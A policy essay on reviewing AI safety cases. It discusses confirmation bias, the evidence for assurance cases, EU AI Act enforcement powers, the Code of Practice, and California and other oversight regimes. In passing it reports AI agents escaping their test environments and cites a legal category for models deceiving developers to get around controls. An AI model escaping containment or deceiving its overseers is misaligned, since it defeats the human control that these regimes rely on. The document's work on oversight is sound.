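Even supporters of safety cases generally accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. The proposed remedies therefore either give someone else the job of finding faults or change what the authors have to write.

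#### Separate critics

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, listed seven common traps in writing safety cases. One is a lack of people with the skills to challenge the argument rather than write it. But appointing a reviewer isn't enough, because QinetiQ, the independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft, did not read the reports. A gatekeeper should therefore ask a critic for a written list of objections and the developer's answers, since a signature alone doesn't show that the critic did any work.

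#### Explicit counter-arguments

Engineers can also record objections inside the safety case, next to the claims they challenge, or write a separate counter-case, as DeepMind's reviewers did. Both methods make doubts harder to ignore, but they can lead a reader to overreact to them. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) points out that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for them had many flaws.

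#### A different claim and better evidence

Kelly and his colleague John McDermid wanted safety case writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and to identify where more work was needed. Haddon-Cave recommended the name "Risk Case" for the same reason. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*. But the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a later manual for military aircraft, still refers to safety cases and begins its worked example with a claim that the aircraft is acceptably safe.

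The manual does limit that claim to a given operation in a given environment. If the air force wants to use the aircraft differently, staff have to check whether the existing argument still applies. If Boeing had similarly limited its assessment to a tail movement of 0.6 degrees, it would have been clear that the increase to 2.5 degrees required a new assessment.

Rules for weighing evidence can also help. If the Nimrod's assessors had weighed evidence for and against a claim as DeepMind's reviewers did, they would have given little weight to the aircraft's 30 years of flying, because a rare fire hazard could easily stay hidden that long. Some researchers go further and calculate a numerical level of confidence for the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any of these methods would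 give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test.

### Evidence on whether safety cases work

David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill examined the general question for NASA in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). An assurance case uses the same kind of structured argument as a safety case, but can also cover properties such as security. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) had already described twelve examples of assurance cases in use.

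Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, summarise the 2017 study. It identified seven claims that supporters make, including these:

- Assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They make it clearer who is responsible for what.
- They offer a more efficient route to certification.
- They are successful where they are suitable.

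The study relied on interviews about people's own experience and on published literature, which contained very little systematic testing. It therefore shows what users believe about assurance cases, not whether the method reduces accidents. The claim about suitability would be especially hard to test, because a supporter could attribute any failure to using the method where it was unsuitable.

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, point out that most other safety activities also lack good evidence of their value, so safety cases should be compared with other ways to spend the money, such as work to meet detailed technical standards. A direct experiment would be expensive because a company would have to assure the same system twice.

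They also want researchers to study how safety cases work. Writing one may help mainly by making engineers understand their system better. If so, automating the work could remove much of the benefit. An AI developer that had a model draft its safety case might produce a better document while its engineers learned less.

#### What failures cannot show

Investigators examined these four cases because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often document review succeeds. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a hazard that will cause an accident unless a reviewer finds it. If document review catches 99% of the hazards, 10 accidents follow, and if it catches 10%, 900 follow. Either way, a writer who picks four of the accidents will find four failed reviews.

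The cases also cannot show which features of a file predict an accident. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general for being too long, too obscure and too often written by outside consultants. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London heard similar complaints. If most files for systems that never failed have the same faults, a gatekeeper cannot use those faults to identify dangerous systems.

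Investigators can also have confirmation bias. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House committee's 737 MAX report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it. Their senior member, Sam Graves, said the investigation had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

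A regulator could get better evidence by choosing approved files at random and having a second team check them by questioning staff and running tests. The number of serious hazards that only the second team found would be a minimum estimate of how many the document review had missed, because both teams could overlook the same hazard.

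## What do AI laws and agreements let reviewers demand?

A developer can release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union or California without an authority's permission. By contrast, Boeing needed a certificate before airlines could fly the 737 MAX, and Volkswagen needed approval for its 2016 diesel models. The law in both the European Union and California requires reports about AI models. EU officials can also demand more information, test a model themselves and stop its release.

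### Documents and answers under the EU AI Act

The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers meant to be used in order, starting with requests for information.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation a developer must legally keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. A reviewer who doubted the training claim in the invented safety file could ask for a written answer and the settings of every training run.

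Under Article 91, the company controls who replies to the Commission. Its authorised representatives or its lawyers supply the information, and the company remains responsible for any errors. The Commission cannot use the article to summon the engineer who ran a disputed experiment. The Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, goes further and lets the Commission interview anyone who consents.

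The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it makes a formal request. *Article 92* lists internal testing and safeguards among the subjects of this dialogue. In its guidance on the powers it gained in August 2026, the European Commission says it prefers such conversations and uses its formal powers only when they are not enough.

A conversation can bring out facts that neither side had thought to write down, but *Article 101* allows fines for false replies to a formal request and does not mention statements made in a dialogue. If an engineer says in a meeting that a monitoring program covered every agent, the AI Office should then ask the same question in a written request.

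### Testing the model and stopping a release

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most advanced models. In the second case, the Office does not have to request documents first, so the order of steps is less strict than Lawfare's description implies.

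The Act mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, also lets officials ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure it runs on, for the ability to change its internal state while using it, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. A company that refuses risks a fine. On paper, these powers exceed most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their embedded evaluators.

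The regulation also lets the Commission make a company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that saw the test questions could train its next model on them or learn which weakness the officials suspected. But the same logs help a company detect stolen credentials or an attempt to copy the weights. The Commission can require logging to be switched off only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality, so the two sides will probably have to agree on another way to watch for theft.

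The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but they could count against the organisations with the most experience, because outside evaluators of leading models usually sign agreements with the companies to get access.

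After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to make changes or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The July regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission can impose these measures only if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because Article 93 refers only to requesting measures.

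A company facing a fine has a right to be heard, but the regulation provides only for a written reply. The company gets at least 21 days and 50 pages for it, plus supporting evidence. The US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Mathews* would support relying on written replies, because AI developers can put their case well on paper. But an oral hearing would also help the Commission, which might learn more from an engineer's unprepared answer than from more pages drafted by lawyers.

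Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions. The company's own staff see only the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. This restriction protects a rival's secrets and might protect an informant, but the employee best able to explain a suspicious training record may never see it.

### The Code of Practice and its model reports

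The AI Act sets general duties, and a voluntary code describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time of its publication.

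The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report covering their test results, how they ran and scored the tests, and why they consider the risks acceptable. The Office receives it unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

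Five samples can reveal a large error but will often miss a smaller one. If a broken tool spoiled one transcript in ten, five random samples would all look normal 59% of the time. With 30 samples, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and should do so for any test the safety argument depends on. The company still supplies the samples, so the Office has to trust that they are random.

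A more serious problem is timing, because the regulator may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it during the first three weeks of a model's public use. The company owes the full report by the day it puts the model on the market, but if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, it must provide an interim report with its justification for accepting the risk, but that report does not have to include the detailed test results or the samples.

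Outside evaluators are supposed to be involved earlier. The Code requires independent external tests for each systemic risk. A company can skip them only if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The European think tank interface had proposed a similar rule, with outside assessment as the default unless a four-week search fails.

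A developer that finds no evaluator can still release its model. The developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account. If it does use evaluators, it must give the AI Office their available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It must also describe the access they had, or arrange for them to describe it to the Office directly. A direct description would help the Office notice if a developer had called a week of restricted prompting "extensive external testing".

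The Code also covers the kind of change Boeing made to MCAS. A company must update its report if a model gains access to new tools or if its use changes in a way that undermines the safety argument. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

### The requests sent in August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Arab 48 reported that it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies later that month and was reviewing the replies in October. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

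Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Some of the requests concern copyright rather than safety. Others followed incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes that such requests are often the first step towards a formal investigation, and that the Commission is building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models.

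Anthropic answered METR's questions voluntarily and could have stopped, whereas a company can be fined for ignoring the Commission's requests or replying carelessly. However, METR published an account of what its questions had changed, while the Commission at first would not name the companies it had written to, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether the Commission's questions were good.

### American state laws

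California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A system card containing this information is enough. The California Legislature (2025) defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

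SB 53 requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An analysis by the California State Assembly states that these summaries are confidential, so state officials see them but the public does not. They cover a period that reviews at release miss. But the developer writes the summaries, and SB 53 gives the office no power to question the staff who wrote them or to test the model.

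Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Members of the public can report incidents too, so people outside the company can contradict its account. The legislature narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, whereas the EU's Code lists near misses as a possible reason to revise a Model Report.

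The Hugging Face attack fell outside California's reporting duty, but a company would probably have to report a similar attack to the EU today. The Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, within five days, with no exception for evaluations.

In September 2026 California's governor signed two more laws about the people who check AI companies. SB 813 creates a framework for the state to designate independent verification organisations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

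These laws could help a gatekeeper avoid an unqualified or conflicted assessor, but they do less to provide access. A registered auditor still needs the developer's agreement, or some other legal power, to read its logs. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

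New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety policies and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress, and reviewers cannot use it unless it becomes law.

### False statements

The EU and California both penalise developers that mislead them, but they treat honest mistakes differently. The European Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect information "intentionally or negligently". California's law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

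Anthropic gave METR an apparently honest but mistaken answer about training pressure. If a company gave the European Commission the same answer without checking its training records, it could be fined for negligence. In California, it would have a defence if its belief had been reasonable. The European rule gives companies a stronger reason to check before they reply, though it may also lead their lawyers to write longer and vaguer replies.

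The maximum fines differ even more. California's legislature cut the maximum civil penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. The European maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. A fine of that size could deter a developer from telling a profitable lie even if it were unlikely to be caught, whereas a $1 million penalty could not. However, the European Commission must keep fines proportionate and may impose far less than the maximum.

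### Access by agreement

The US and British governments have institutes that test advanced models with the developers' cooperation. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. In its first year, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) focused on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. It argues that government evaluators can draw on national security expertise and information that private testers lack.

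Such an institute may learn more than a regulator with stronger powers, because a company that trusts the testers can tell them which results worried its own staff. No statute can require that kind of help. But a developer could withdraw, or offer a model too late for a proper test. The institute could then report its concerns to ministers, but it could not order the company to delay the release.

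The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so an auditor could not use it to compel a company to hand over records. Agreements like these are most useful to a gatekeeper that can refuse approval on its own authority. A company board, for example, could decide not to release any model that a government institute had been unable to test.

### Compulsory questioning after the event

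The strongest powers to question people about AI safety come from older laws, and officials normally use them once something has gone wrong.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, opened an investigation into AI companies in 2026. Its investigators can demand documents, written answers and sworn oral testimony. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. In a civil case, the state's lawyers can demand records and question witnesses under oath before trial. They can name a particular employee to question, or make the company send the people most qualified to speak on a subject. Article 91 has no equivalent to either power.

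In the invented dispute over the training claim, a lawyer could therefore question the engineer who set up the experiment, and the engineer could not send a colleague from the legal department instead.

Australian parliamentary committees have also questioned AI companies. A committee can call witnesses and press them in public, and courts cannot use their testimony against them, which may make them more candid. But each committee member usually has little time for questions and no access to the company's systems. An Australian committee would also struggle to compel an executive who stayed in California to testify.

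This questioning tends to be slow, and a court may keep the most useful documents confidential. Being questioned also makes companies defensive. An engineer who expects a lawsuit may write less down, which would leave the next safety reviewer with a poorer record.

The table compares these instruments. "By agreement" means that the reviewer gets what the company accepts.

| Instrument | Who reviews, and when | Documents and written answers | Raw data and model access | Interviews or hearing |
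|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2026 procedural rules | AI Office, when the legal conditions are met | On demand | On demand, up to the access employees have | No power to interview; written reply before a fine |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators before release; AI Office at release or up to 15 business days later | Unredacted Model Report | Five samples per test, more on request; model access for outside evaluators | None |
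| California SB 53 | The public at release; a state office about every three months | Published report; confidential summaries | None | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State-recognised assessors, when engaged | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| US and UK institutes | Government testers, often before release | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| FTC investigation | FTC staff, usually after a suspected breach | On demand | Records on demand | Sworn testimony |
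| Lawsuit by California | The state's lawyers, after filing | Through court procedure | Records, through court procedure | Sworn questioning, then cross-examination at trial |

None of these laws and agreements requires a developer to get a reviewer's approval before releasing a model, whereas a nuclear or drug company has to satisfy its regulator first. The Commission's power to block a model comes closest, but the Commission has to find grounds to use it.

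### Should officials have to approve a release?

Supporters of approval can point out that some releases are irreversible. The Commission can order the recall of a model that runs on its developer's servers, but if the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies that the order will not remove. Most regulators also have the most leverage before a launch, as the Volkswagen case showed.

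Virkkunen said competition creates a clear danger of companies releasing products they have not tested enough. She added that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

The objection about staff is serious. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office needed many more specialists. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they supported expanding its safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted the office to copy the British institute's higher pay and faster hiring.

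The number of reviewers needed depends on how deep the review goes. The chairs expected about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. If ten companies each submitted four reports a year, and each report took four person-months to read properly, as DeepMind's safety case did, thirteen full-time reviewers could read them all. Ten reviews as large as the one for the Turkey Point reactors would need about 450. An office of 200 could therefore read every report carefully but would have to choose which models to test in depth.

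The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, argues that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. This knowledge is a good reason to keep the burden of proof on the developer, but a weaker argument against requiring regulatory approval, since aircraft manufacturers also know their products better than the regulators who approve them.

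An approval process would more often require giving additional groups access to a model's weights, and each such group is another target for thieves. But a regulator that can see confidential material can check claims that a company could never prove in public.

An approval requirement might also create false confidence. If the AI Office lacked the staff to find a flaw, its approval would still reassure customers, and the developer could cite it in court. Approval at the point of sale would also come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Covering that risk would require a check before a company first gave a powerful model access to its internal systems, when the company might be changing the model every week.

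A waiting period would be a smaller step. Under American merger law, large companies must notify the authorities and normally wait 30 days before completing a deal. The deal can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. An AI law could similarly require the full Model Report, with its test results and samples, 20 business days before release. Officials who found nothing wrong would not have to approve the release, so a staff shortage would delay it by four weeks at most. If they found a gap, they could question the company while it still had a reason to answer quickly.
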